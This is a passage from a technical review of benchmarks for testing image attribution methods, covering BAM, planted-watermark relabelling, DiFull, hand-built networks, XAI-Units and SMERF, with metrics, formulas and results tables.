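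|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.310 | 0.666 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.024 | 0.051 | 0.301 | 0.630 | 79.9% | 97.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.285 | 0.633 | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.320 | 0.205 | 0.693 | 91.0% | 80.4% |
| CEBP | 0.268 | 0.231 | 0.653 | 0.774 | 79.7% | 71.7% |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the best MCS but the worst MCR. Li and colleagues attribute its poor MCR to its coarse maps, which come from a 7 × 7 grid and spill over the object's outline. In VGG16 the grid is 14 × 14, and Grad-CAM rises to second place. MCR therefore removes one bias but partly measures how sharp a map is, which is separate from whether the method found the right object.

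The plain gradient's excellent IDR holds up on both networks and on far more images than in 2019. Grad-CAM's IDR is less consistent, ranking second on ResNet-50 but fourth on VGG16. Guided Backpropagation has an IDR of 97.3% on VGG16 even though its maps hardly depend on what a network has learned, which is a real example of the weakness that the edge detector illustrates. A method's rank can also depend heavily on the metric, as CEBP has the best MCR and the worst IDR on both networks.

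Li and colleagues also saw rankings change when they kept the same network design and metric but varied other settings. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) reports a similar pattern across a wider selection of methods, metrics and datasets, and concludes that different metrics seem to measure different properties of the maps.

### When the object matters more than what it covers

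IDR counts an attribution map as wrong whenever the object scores at least as high as the scenery it covers. BAM's accuracy checks support ranking the object below the scenery only on average, but IDR applies that ranking to every image.

When Yang and Kim removed the object, the scene model became more confident on most of the images it had classified correctly. In those images, the scenery supported the correct answer more than the object did. In the rest, the scenery apparently didn't, so a faithful map could score the object at least as high as the scenery, and IDR would count this as an error. If the change in confidence is a fair measure of importance, a perfect method would have an IDR of about 80% or 87%, depending on which of their two published figures is right, and a higher score would not necessarily be better.

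Confidence may have risen because the object had been lowering the score for the correct scene, in which case the object did matter. A method that reports signed contributions would give it a negative score, which Yang and Kim set to zero. The object would then score lower than useful scenery, as IDR requires. A method that reports only the size of an effect could correctly give the same object a high score and fail the test.

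For the plain gradient, a negative value means that making a pixel brighter would lower the class score. It doesn't show whether the pixel's current value counts for or against the class. Discarding negative gradients therefore removes pixels that the network may be highly sensitive to. Yang and Kim's focus on false positives is a reason to ignore negative contributions, but not negative gradients.

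In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) made the broader objection that such tests assume a network can't learn to use an irrelevant object, and so would mark a method wrong for correctly reporting that use. This objection mostly doesn't apply to MCS, because MCS needs only a difference between two networks, and BAM's accuracy checks establish one. It is a bigger problem for IDR, since a network may use the object in a few images even if it ignores it in most.

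### What the optimised patch can show

Yang and Kim chose IIR's 10% threshold by visual inspection, judging that a person could see the difference in most methods' maps once the region's average changed by more than that. They acknowledge that the right threshold depends on the application. They also calculated the average percentage change, which needs no threshold and ranked the methods in roughly the same order.

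Even with averaging, percentage changes can exaggerate small differences. A region whose score rises from 0.01 to 0.02 has changed by 100%, though nobody would notice on a heatmap that runs from 0 to 1. A method that correctly gave the region almost no importance could therefore fail. IIR also counts decreases in score as failures. If adding the dog lowered the region's score from 0.40 to 0.30, the map would fail, even though it highlighted the dog less than the bamboo. Yang and Kim call the failure rate, $1-\mathrm{IIR}$, a false positive rate, but it includes these decreases too.

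Discarding negative attribution scores causes a more serious problem. For example, a linear model might have the output $x_1-x_2$ for a region of two pixels. The patch changes the pixel values from 3 and 1 to 6 and 4, so the output stays at 2. The gradient is 1 for the first pixel and −1 for the second in both cases, so the gradient map doesn't change and passes. Gradient times input gives contributions of 3 and −1 before the patch, and 6 and −4 after it. These are exactly right for a linear model, and their average is 1 both times. But if the negative contributions are set to zero, the average rises from 1.5 to 3, and the method fails.

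In a linear model the gradient is the same for every image, so it would pass IIR whatever the patch looked like. Because gradient times input and Integrated Gradients fail the test, Yang and Kim question the common practice of multiplying an attribution by the input. The linear example suggests that these methods may instead fail because they try to measure contributions, which can change and cancel out even when the output stays the same. IIR, as Yang and Kim compute it, partly favours one definition of importance over another, which relative tests were supposed to avoid. Such cancellation may explain some of the failures in over 80% of images, though deep networks are not linear and the example can't show how many.

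Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, used optimised patches for a stricter test. They started with an image of random noise and a network trained on ImageNet, then optimised one patch to activate a chosen class and a second to activate a different class. They also adjusted the second patch to have as little effect as possible on the first class's score, whether or not the first patch was present. They call this second patch a null feature, and a map explaining the first class should give it no importance.

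IIR, by contrast, tests the dog patch only with the rest of the picture in place, and a method can do well while giving the region a high score, as long as the score was also high before the patch was added. Averaged over 1,000 generated images, the plain gradient's null-feature score was 0.835 (lower is better), compared with 0.534 for Integrated Gradients and 0.135 for Grad-CAM. The gradient's good IIR in 2019 therefore shows that its score for the region was stable, not that it gives low scores to things without influence. Grad-CAM did well on both tests. However, the null-feature images are patches on noise, so they are even less like ordinary photographs than BAM's pasted scenes.

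Khakzar and colleagues also show how the result of one test can affect the interpretation of another. They generated pairs of patches that were each sufficient to produce the same output, so a fair method should credit both. Guided Backpropagation had the best score on this test. But it also gave considerable credit to null features, with a score of 0.704, so it may have credited both patches only because it highlights whatever is in the image.

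BAM's three metrics are also limited because they only use scores from inside the object's region. In the scene model, a method could highlight the wrong part of the bamboo forest, or miss the part that the network relied on most, and MCS wouldn't change as long as the dog's score stayed the same. MCS does fall if a method overlooks the object in the object model, but it also falls if the method gives the object too much importance in the scene model, so MCS alone can't be used to tell the two errors apart. Yang and Kim present their metrics as a starting point and leave tests for false negatives (important features that a method misses) to later work.

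## Whether the model really uses the planted feature

A network can ignore a planted feature that predicts the label perfectly, because training improves accuracy and doesn't favour any particular cue. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes images in which objects in the centre and objects at the edge both determined the label. A network trained on them classified every training image correctly, but a test showed that it used only the objects at the edge. A correct attribution map for this network would leave the centre blank, but a benchmark that took all the planted objects as the right answer would count that as an error.

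Many different models can be equally good on the same data, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that even in a dataset of only squares and circles, a perfect classifier might recognise a square from its whole shape, its straight sides or just its corners.

Researchers who test explanations of graph neural networks, which classify sets of linked nodes instead of pictures, ran into the same difficulty. A common design plants a "house", a triangle on top of a square, and treats the whole house as the correct explanation. Himmelhuber et al. (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found that for several types of node the triangle or the square alone predicted the label almost as well, so a network does not have to learn the whole house. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes a network trained to tell graphs containing a house from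 graphs containing a cycle. The network learned to recognize only the house and classified everything else as a cycle. It did not use any part of the cycle as evidence, so an attribution method that failed to highlight the cycle was not wrong.

An attribution map can also match the planted region and still misrepresent what the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that an attribution can overlap perfectly with an annotated region while the model relies on features outside it.

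### The dispute over two benchmarks

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Been Kim, planted a background instead of an object, putting every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. They trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, and it was 97% accurate on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them. The researchers took this as confirmation that the network had learned the spurious background, and drew up an ideal attribution map that gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal.

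Adebayo and colleagues compared 15 attribution methods with this ideal map using structural similarity, an index of how alike two images look, which equals 1 for identical images. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. They also used a looser standard, multiplying the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background. Every method then scored between 0.78 and 0.98, with VarGrad rising from 0.075 to 0.98. The looser standard mainly measures whether a method treats the background the same way with and without an animal, which even an edge detector would do. Guided Backpropagation, which barely depends on what a network has learned, scored 0.82 on it, and the plain gradient scored 0.83.

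Zhou and colleagues dispute the ideal map. They trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. As in the caption experiment, a network that can classify correctly without a cue may still use it when it is present. A map that highlighted the dog could therefore have been right. Pictures of dogs against the sky and birds against bamboo would be more informative, because the two cues would point to different answers.

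Zhou and colleagues object that BAM's scene models can rely on the scenery alone. They also point out that BAM's removal checks use images unlike the training data. A network may fail on an object against plain grey because it does not use objects, or because the grey background makes it behave erratically.

Their next objection is that cutting an animal out of a picture leaves a hole whose shape reveals the animal. Some maps in the dog-and-bird study highlighted the background right up to the dog's edge and left the dog itself blank. Adebayo and colleagues could count such a map as evidence that the dog didn't matter, but a network that recognised dogs by their outlines could produce the same map. BAM's check for objects leaves no hole, because it restores the original photograph. But if the object model recognised a bird partly from the scenery along its edge, BAM's metrics would give a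 map no credit for correctly highlighting that scenery.

A network can also use the absence of a feature. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A network can classify every image correctly by using only the top edge, and the correct attribution map for a negative image would then highlight the empty top edge. A benchmark that expects attribution on the bottom watermark would reject this map.

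Yang and Kim have a good reply for their main pair of networks, because BAM requires only that the two differ. The scenery gives no clue to the object, so the object model's 91% accuracy must depend on the objects or their outlines. This argument doesn't require any unusual images. The scene model stayed accurate on ordinary photographs with no object in them.

The objections apply more strongly to the ten dog models. In all of their training sets, the scenery was enough to identify the scene, so the networks didn't need to use the dog. The only evidence that some did comes from removing it. A network could also use the dog's absence as a cue, which would be hard to score because Yang and Kim pasted the objects at random positions.

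### Making the planted feature necessary

Zhou and colleagues address this problem by making the original cues unreliable, so that no network can do well without the planted one. They first reassign labels at random. In a task with two classes, each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the other label. Whether a label changes doesn't depend on the image. With 1,000 photographs of two species of tern and $r = 0.7$, about 700 photographs keep the correct label and 300 get the wrong one.

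A network that identifies every tern perfectly can now do one of two things. It can give the bird's real name, which matches the new label with probability $r$, or it can always give the other name, which matches with probability $1-r$. Its expected accuracy without any further information is therefore at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r).$$

At $r = 0.5$ the bird gives no information about the label, and the cap is 50%. With more classes, a table of reassignment probabilities replaces $r$, and the cap is the table's largest entry.

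The second step plants a change that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every image that is now positive. The watermark predicts the new label perfectly, so a network can reach 100% accuracy, but only by using it. BAM's object labels work in much the same way, since a network that uses only the scenery can reach at most 10%.

The third step marks out where the information is. The effective region of a change is the set of pixels that it alters. Zhou and colleagues take the union of these regions over all the changes that an image could have received, whichever class it belongs to, and call it the joint effective region:

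$$\phi_\cup(x)=\bigcup_{l}\phi_l(x).$$

If only positive images get a watermark, the region for a negative image is where the watermark would have been. If a watermark can appear anywhere within a rectangle, the region is the whole rectangle. Defining the region this way accounts for absence, because a network that responds to a missing watermark is still using that part of the picture. It also accounts for outlines, because nothing outside the region carries information about which change was made.

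The last step is to train a network, check that its accuracy is above the cap and calculate how much of the map's attribution falls inside the region:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\phi_\cup}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. A network might read only the first letter of a watermark, and a map that highlighted only that letter could still get full marks. The measure uses absolute values, so unlike BAM's metrics it doesn't discard negative scores.

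A network could exceed the cap on a small test set by luck. Zhou and colleagues bound the chance of this with the binomial distribution. Their test sets have 100 images of each species, or 200 in all, and 95% accuracy means at least 190 correct answers. For a network that doesn't use the planted change, the probability of this is at most

$$\sum_{n=190}^{200}\binom{200}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{200-n}.$$

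This comes to about $1.5\times10^{-44}$ at $r=0.5$ and $5.6\times10^{-19}$ at $r=0.7$. So luck can't plausibly explain a network reaching 95% accuracy, even if a hundred networks were trained. But 75% accuracy at $r=0.7$ would be poor evidence that a network uses the planted feature, since a network limited to the birds could reach it about 7% of the time.

The guarantee applies to the network's accuracy, whereas an attribution map usually explains a score. Suppose the watermark moves the score up or down by 5 points and the species moves it by 1. The prediction always follows the watermark and the accuracy is perfect, yet a sixth of the total contribution comes from the bird, so a faithful map would put about 83% of its attribution inside the region. Zhou and colleagues expect a share close to 100% at $r = 0.5$, because distraction by other features can account for at most 5% of the answers.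 This is reasonable, since random labels give a network no reason to learn about the bird, but it doesn't strictly follow from the accuracy.

### How five attribution methods did

The main experiments used four pairs of bird species that a trained network often confused. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each species from Flickr and planted one of five changes: blurring around the edges, dimming in the centre, a vertical stripe with shifted colours, a vertical stripe of noisy pixels, or a watermark reading "IMG" followed by four random digits. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from random starting weights, each with a randomly chosen pair of species and type of change. They set $r$ to 0.5 and altered only the positive images. Seventy per cent of the networks were more than 95% accurate, and the comparison of attribution methods used only these.

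None of the five methods (plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently put nearly all its attribution inside the joint effective region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. A map that spread its scores evenly would have placed 40% there, so SHAP got about halfway from an uninformative map to a perfect one. SHAP's success depended strongly on the type of change.

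Part of the shortfall may come from faint speckle outside the region. A large image has many pixels there, and their small scores can add up to a large share of the total even if the brightest part of the map is in the right place. This would matter more to a user who wanted to know how much the watermark contributed than to one who only wanted to notice it.

The maps were often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks predicted "negative" unless they detected a watermark. They also point out that methods such as LIME can hide an existing watermark but can't easily add a missing one.

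It is less clear that the maps for these negative images were wrong. *DT+GNN* argues that when a constant built into a network produces its answer by default, nothing in the input should count as important. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes the same problem in discussing Faber and colleagues' work on graph benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues' position is also defensible, because adding a watermark in the empty space would have changed the answer. The disagreement is about whether an explanation should compare the picture with one that has a watermark. If nothing in the input counts as important, a faithful map of a negative image might be close to zero everywhere, and dividing by its tiny total would make random noise look like misplaced attribution.

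Zhou and colleagues then followed the networks through training. As accuracy rises above 50%, a network must be relying more on the planted change, so the share of attribution inside the region should rise too. This rise was clearest for SHAP with watermarks, and slight or noisy for the other methods and changes.

They also varied how visible the change was while keeping its region the same, for example by printing the watermark in type from 7 to 15 pixels high. Only SHAP's attribution to watermarks increased consistently with visibility. Attribution that stayed high at every level of visibility would also be acceptable, since a faint mark can matter as much to a network as a bold one. But no method was reliable for the faint changes, which people would most need help to find.

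Another experiment raised $r$ from 0.5 to 1.0, so that the birds became informative again. There is then no single correct division of importance between the planted region $M$ and the original picture $O$. Zhou and colleagues derive a minimum for the planted region from the Shapley value, treating the two as players who jointly produce the network's accuracy. If $a(F)$ is the expected accuracy when only the information in $F$ is available, the planted region's value is

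$$v(M)=\tfrac12\big[a(M)-a(\varnothing)+a(M\cup O)-a(O)\big].$$

With no information, accuracy is 0.5. The planted change determines the label, so $a(M)$ and $a(M\cup O)$ both equal the network's normal accuracy, $p$. The original picture can give at most $r$. Substituting these gives $v(M)\ge\frac12(2p-r-0.5)$. The two players share a total gain of $p-0.5$, so the planted region's share of it is

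$$\bar v(M)\ \ge\ \frac{2p-r-0.5}{2p-1}.$$

For $p=0.95$ and $r=0.7$, this is $0.7/0.9$, so at least about 78% of the credit should go to the planted region.

SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as it should. The plain gradient's attribution stayed roughly within the permitted range, but only for images with a watermark. Neither pattern appeared for the other four changes. Zhou and colleagues find it concerning that even SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, often gave attributions outside the range.

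This result is weaker evidence against the methods than the results at $r=0.5$. SHAP divides the output for one image among its pixels, while the bound divides accuracy over a whole dataset between two regions, so the two need not agree. The bound also partly measures what information is available instead of what the network uses. At $r=1$, a network could identify every bird correctly without using the watermark, and the calculation would still give the watermark half the credit, because the watermark alone is enough to predict the label. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the definition has a counterintuitive consequence of this kind and leave open whether it is reasonable.

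One experiment tested attention weights, which some researchers read as measures of a word's importance. It gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so that only the articles predicted the label. The network was over 97% accurate, but it gave the articles only 8.6% of its attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

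Zhou and colleagues recommend that before developers analyse a real model, they train one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights that feature.

### Cutting the connections inside a network

Reassigning labels makes it almost certain that a trained network relies on a region, but doesn't determine how the network uses it. Other researchers design part or all of the network, so that they can tell from the design what influences the output.

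Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, change only the network's connections. They start from an earlier test that arranges four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measures how much of the attribution for one class falls on the matching photograph. This test has a weakness because the network takes the whole grid as input. If two photographs show different dog breeds, features of the second dog can raise the score for the first breed, and an attribution map that highlights both dogs may be correct.

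In Rao and colleagues' version, called DiFull, each photograph passes separately through the network's convolutional layers and has its own classifier at the end. The other three photographs can't affect that classifier's output, so any attribution to them is wrong. They used ordinary VGG11 and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, and chose photographs that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence. They put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it.

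Gradient-based methods scored almost perfectly on DiFull because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. In the ordinary grid, where everything was connected, the same methods spread their attribution almost evenly over the four photographs when applied to the input pixels. A good DiFull score therefore shows that a method assigns little or no importance to completely disconnected pixels, but it shows little about how the method divides importance among connected ones. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for the attributions inside the target photograph.

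Grad-CAM gives each pattern the same weight wherever it occurs in the grid, so it highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could have influenced the score. RISE covers the picture with random masks and credits the pixels that were visible when the score was high. It gave noisy maps for about half the images. A disconnected pixel can get credit merely by being visible at the same time as an important one.

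Grad-CAM's error is definite, but it depends on the network having been altered. Many ordinary classifiers average the evidence from all positions before giving a score, so both photographs of the class would contribute and highlighting both would be correct. Rao and colleagues accept that DiFull is a constructed setting not seen in typical networks. They also tested DiPart, a more natural version in which each classifier can pick up some information from across the borders, and the results were very similar.

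### Setting every weight by hand

Zhang and colleagues, who showed that a perfect network could ignore half of the planted objects, avoid training altogether. In their main test, a convolutional network with 17 layers and 675,033 hand-set parameters has to find the most common colour among coloured patches on a dark background. Its first job is to recognise a particular brightness value. The function

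$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 for whole numbers above $i$ and 0 for the rest. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ therefore leaves 1 only when $x$ is exactly $N$. Three of these detectors, for red, green and blue, combine into a colour detector:

$$C=\mathrm{ReLU}(I_R+I_G+I_B-2).$$

This is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour. Every patch pixel matters equally, and pixels of the other colours count against the chosen one, so the correct map is known, including its signs.

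A method passed if its F1 score, which combines how much of its attribution is correct with how much of the correct region it finds, was at least 0.5. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline matched the true background, a dark grey with a value of 20 out of 255. LIME passed or failed depending on which program divided the image into superpixels. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

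Because they had complete control, Zhang and colleagues could also measure how badly unfamiliar images disturb removal tests. They added channels that respond unpredictably to any colour outside the design, imitating a trained network's erratic behaviour on unfamiliar images. They then ranked the attribution methods with an insertion test, which restores pixels in order of importance and records the output, and compared this ranking with the true one. The rank correlation was only moderate without the erratic channels (0.42) and close to zero with them (0.02). For a deletion test, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

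Zhang and colleagues note that a method that fails on one network can't be faithful on every network of that type, though one that passes may still fail on another. Failures also need careful interpretation, because their colour detector responds to one exact colour out of nearly 17 million and is flat almost everywhere else, which is a hard case for any method that relies on slopes. They concede that the design does not fully resemble a trained network.

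Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, remove the network as well. In one of their experiments the "model" is a formula that returns the fraction of an object's pixels still visible:

$$\nu(S)=\frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|},$$

where $S$ is the set of visible pixels and $G$ is the object. Each object pixel adds exactly $1/|G|$ whatever else is visible, so its Shapley value is $1/|G|$ and every other pixel's is zero. There is no doubt about the right answer. But Grad-CAM can't take part, since there are no layers to examine, and the formula doesn't test how a method copes with features whose effects depend on one another.

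### Certainty against resemblance

*XAI-Units* gives the most direct evidence on how much the hand-building matters, because it tests the same attribution methods on hand-built networks and on networks trained to do the same tasks. Each task checks one small behaviour, like a unit test in software. Most of the tasks use short lists of numbers instead of images. In one, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs; in another, some inputs cancel the effect of others; and in a third, some inputs make no difference to the output.

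The table shows some of the average errors. Lower is better, and rows for different tasks aren't comparable.

| Task | Attribution method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Cancelling inputs | Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Cancelling inputs | Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Logical OR | Gradient times input | 3.287 | 0.066 |
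| Logical OR | Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Irrelevant inputs | DeepLIFT | 62.915 | 0.002 |

The last row shows why it helps to know for certain which features the network uses. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back to the input. In this task, some inputs add the same amount to every class's logit. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so these inputs don't affect them and should get no attribution. DeepLIFT's huge error on the hand-built network led the researchers to a mistake in Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalisation step to the probabilities instead of the logits. Once they moved the step, the error fell to zero. On the trained networks, the error had been too small to prompt a search for a mistake.

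The rows for logical OR show the disadvantage. The trained networks computed the function almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, but the error of gradient times input was about 50 times as large on the hand-built networks as on the trained ones. A likely reason is that the inputs are always 1 or −1. Two networks can give the same outputs at all these points but have very different slopes there, and the gradient measures the slope. A poor score on the hand-built network therefore applies to that particular wiring, and trained networks may be wired differently.

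The same applies to cancelling inputs. A unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10c)$, with $x$ between 0 and 1, outputs $x$ when $c=0$ and zero when $c=1$. When $c=1$ its gradient is also zero, so Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero attributes nothing to either input. Shapley value sampling sometimes adds $x$ before $c$, so it detects the effect of each. *XAI-Units* suggests that gradient-based methods do better on trained networks because these spread the cancellation over many units, which seldom all output zero at once. However, the trained networks were inaccurate on this task, with a mean squared error of 0.160, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from the attribution methods.

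Building a model by hand also doesn't settle how to define importance. *XAI-Units* computes most of the scores it treats as correct by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero, and recording the change in the output. A method that defines importance differently can be rated poorly even if it accurately describes the model's known mechanism.

The image and text tests in *XAI-Units* use trained models, which aren't fully guaranteed to use the planted feature. In one image test, coloured shapes appear equally often on every background, so the background carries no information. For a convolutional network, the three attribution methods tested placed about 95% of their attribution inside the shape. For a vision transformer, which compares patches from all over the picture, they placed about 70% there. The transformer may have been using the background, or the methods may explain transformers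 badly, and the test can't show which. In the text test, a language model learns to respond to a trigger word. The same method, which deletes one word at a time, scored 0.078 on one version of the model and a perfect 1.000 on another that responded to the trigger more reliably, so the difference comes from the models.

Hand-built networks are therefore best for finding outright mistakes, such as a misplaced line of code or attribution to a disconnected photograph, because one clear failure is enough to reveal them. Zhou and colleagues' relabelled images are a better test of how methods handle what networks learn in training. However, they establish only which region matters, and they do so by training the network on labels that have little or nothing to do with the rest of the picture.

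## Decisions that depend on several features at once

The tests described so far mostly check whether a method can find one planted feature. A network that relies on a watermark does so in every image, so a method can pass by highlighting the watermark wherever it appears. Other networks rely on different features in different images. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a network trained to detect baseball bats, which might rely on the glove when there is a hitter in the picture and on the bat itself when there isn't. A correct map would highlight the glove in some pictures and ignore it in others. A method that highlighted every object the network ever uses would do badly on this network, even though it would do well on one that relies on a single cue.

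### A letter and two boxes

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar's benchmark, SMERF, uses images of 64 by 64 pixels with white objects on a black background. An image can contain a letter (A or B), a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4), all at random positions. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 12 combinations, called buckets. The researchers label the buckets according to seven different rules and train a separate convolutional network for each rule. Two rules depend on one object, and a third gives the label 1 only if both boxes are present. In the other four, one object determines which of the others affect the label.

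Under one of these conditional rules, if the large box is present, the label is 1 when the small box is also present and 0 when it isn't. If the large box is absent, the label is 0 for the letter A and 1 for the letter B. The table shows what a correct map should highlight and avoid, according to SMERF.

| Bucket | Objects in the image | Label | Highlight | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Undefined | – | – |
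| 2 | A | 0 | A | – |
| 3 | B | 1 | B | – |
| 4 | Small box | Undefined | – | – |
| 5 | A, small box | 0 | A | Small box |
| 6 | B, small box | 1 | B | Small box |
| 7 | Large box | 0 | Large box | – |
| 8 | A, large box | 0 | Large box | A |
| 9 | B, large box | 0 | Large box | B |
| 10 | Both boxes | 1 | Both boxes | – |
| 11 | A, both boxes | 1 | Both boxes | A |
| 12 | B, both boxes | 1 | Both boxes | B |

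To check that a network has learned its rule, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar test it on new images from every bucket that has a label. Many buckets differ by a single object, so a network that ignored a relevant object or used an irrelevant one would make mistakes in at least one bucket. For this rule, accuracy was at least 97.5% in nine of the ten buckets and about 91% in bucket 12. *COCOLogic-V2* (2026) applies a similar idea to photographs, with rules such as "either a dog or a car" and test images that break a rule in only one respect.

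### Scoring a map against a mask

A mask marks the pixels that a map should highlight. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total attribution that falls inside the mask, which is also how Zhou and colleagues scored their maps. Two other common scores use only the ranking of the pixels. Let $G$ be the set of pixels in the mask and $P$ the highest-scoring pixels in the map, as many of them as there are in $G$. Then

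$$\mathrm{IOU}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P\cup G|},\qquad \mathrm{Rank}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|G|}.$$

The first is intersection over union, which SMERF computes after blurring the map. The second is relevance rank accuracy, which Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) introduced together with mass accuracy in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Both are still used, for example in the time series software package described in *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026).

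SMERF's main scores apply mass accuracy to two sets of objects. The primary attribution focus level (primary focus) is the share of attribution on the objects a map should highlight, and the secondary focus is the share on the objects it should avoid. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar count a map as a success if its primary focus is above 0.5, and as a failure if its secondary focus is higher than its primary focus.

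Without blurring, intersection over union and rank accuracy always rank maps of the same image in the same order. If the rank accuracy is $r$, the intersection over union is $r/(2-r)$, so a rank accuracy of two-thirds gives an intersection over union of 0.5. Mass accuracy can give a very different result. The following invented maps all use SMERF's boxes and give every pixel of the relevant box a score of 1.

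| Relevant box | Scores elsewhere | Rank accuracy and IOU | Primary focus | Secondary focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 on the small box | 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Small | 0.8 on the large box | 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Large | 0.01 on the background | 1 | 0.71 | – |
| Small | 0.01 on the background | 1 | 0.28 | – |

In all four maps the relevant box has the highest scores, so rank accuracy and intersection over union are perfect. The primary focus depends heavily on the size of the box, because the large box has 100 pixels and the small one 16, while even a faint background adds up over about 4,000 pixels. Conversely, a map that put all its attribution on ten pixels of the large box would have perfect mass accuracy but a rank accuracy of about 0.1, and that map might still be right if the network recognises the box by its corners.

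A fixed threshold of 0.5 is harder to reach for small objects, because a map that spreads attribution evenly would put 2.4% of it on the large box and 0.4% on the small one. Baer's package can adjust two other ranking scores for the size of the mask. Small objects are also difficult for methods with coarse maps, so *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) includes very small shapes in its synthetic images.

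None of these scores is well suited to a rule that requires two objects. Suppose the rule requires both boxes and a map highlights only the large one. The map's primary focus is 1. The large box makes up 100 of the mask's 116 pixels, so rank accuracy is at least 0.86 and intersection over union is at least 0.76. The map passes every threshold even though it leaves out the small box.

### What SMERF found

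Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar tested 15 attribution methods, counting variants. For the two rules that depend on a single object, most methods had an average primary focus above 0.5. The exceptions were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and an older, related method called DeconvNet.

Even with these simple rules, the scores fell as more objects appeared in the image. Part of the attribution moved from the relevant object to the irrelevant ones, although the networks' answers didn't depend on them. One of the two versions of DeepLIFT was the only method that succeeded in every bucket containing both relevant and irrelevant objects. Intersection over union hardly changed with the number of objects, because it uses only the top-scoring pixels.

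With the five rules that combine objects, primary focus fell for every method. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) only narrowly reached 0.5 on average, while Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP fell further. LRP starts with the class score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it. In one version, unit $i$ receives

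$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}R_j,$$

where $z_i$ is its activity, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$, $z_j$ is the total input to unit $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

That version of LRP was the only method that succeeded in every bucket under a rule that combined objects. Its success is modest because it occurred under the rule that requires both boxes, where only two of the 12 buckets (11 and 12) contain both something to highlight and something to avoid. Nine of the other buckets contain nothing to highlight, and SMERF doesn't compute a primary focus for such images.

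Results also varied widely between buckets. Under the conditional rule in the table, most methods succeeded in a bucket that had the small box but no large box, and all of them failed in buckets with the large box. Object size can't explain all the failures. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar also compared the average attribution per pixel, which doesn't favour large objects, and in some buckets the irrelevant objects still scored much higher than the relevant ones.

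Differences between the networks weaken the comparison between simple and combined rules. Smaller networks couldn't reach near-perfect accuracy on the combined rules, so the researchers added a convolutional layer and a fully connected layer for those rules and, for the conditional rules, used far more training images. However, scores also fell under the combined rules with AlexNet and VGG16, two standard image networks, and with networks trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which are small image changes meant to cause mistakes. Adversarial training improved the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on the simple rules, but every method still did worse on the combined ones. Using photographs as backgrounds lowered the worst scores further.

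Integrated Gradients produced similar maps for all seven rules, highlighting essentially every object in the image, so a user couldn't easily tell which rule the network had learned. In one example, the large box seemed to be the most important object even for a network whose rule used only the letter. Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) found related errors with hand-built networks in *BEAM*. Methods highlighted every instance of a concept when only some contributed to the output, and they didn't show when an image belonged to a class because a feature was absent.

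### Questions about rendered scenes

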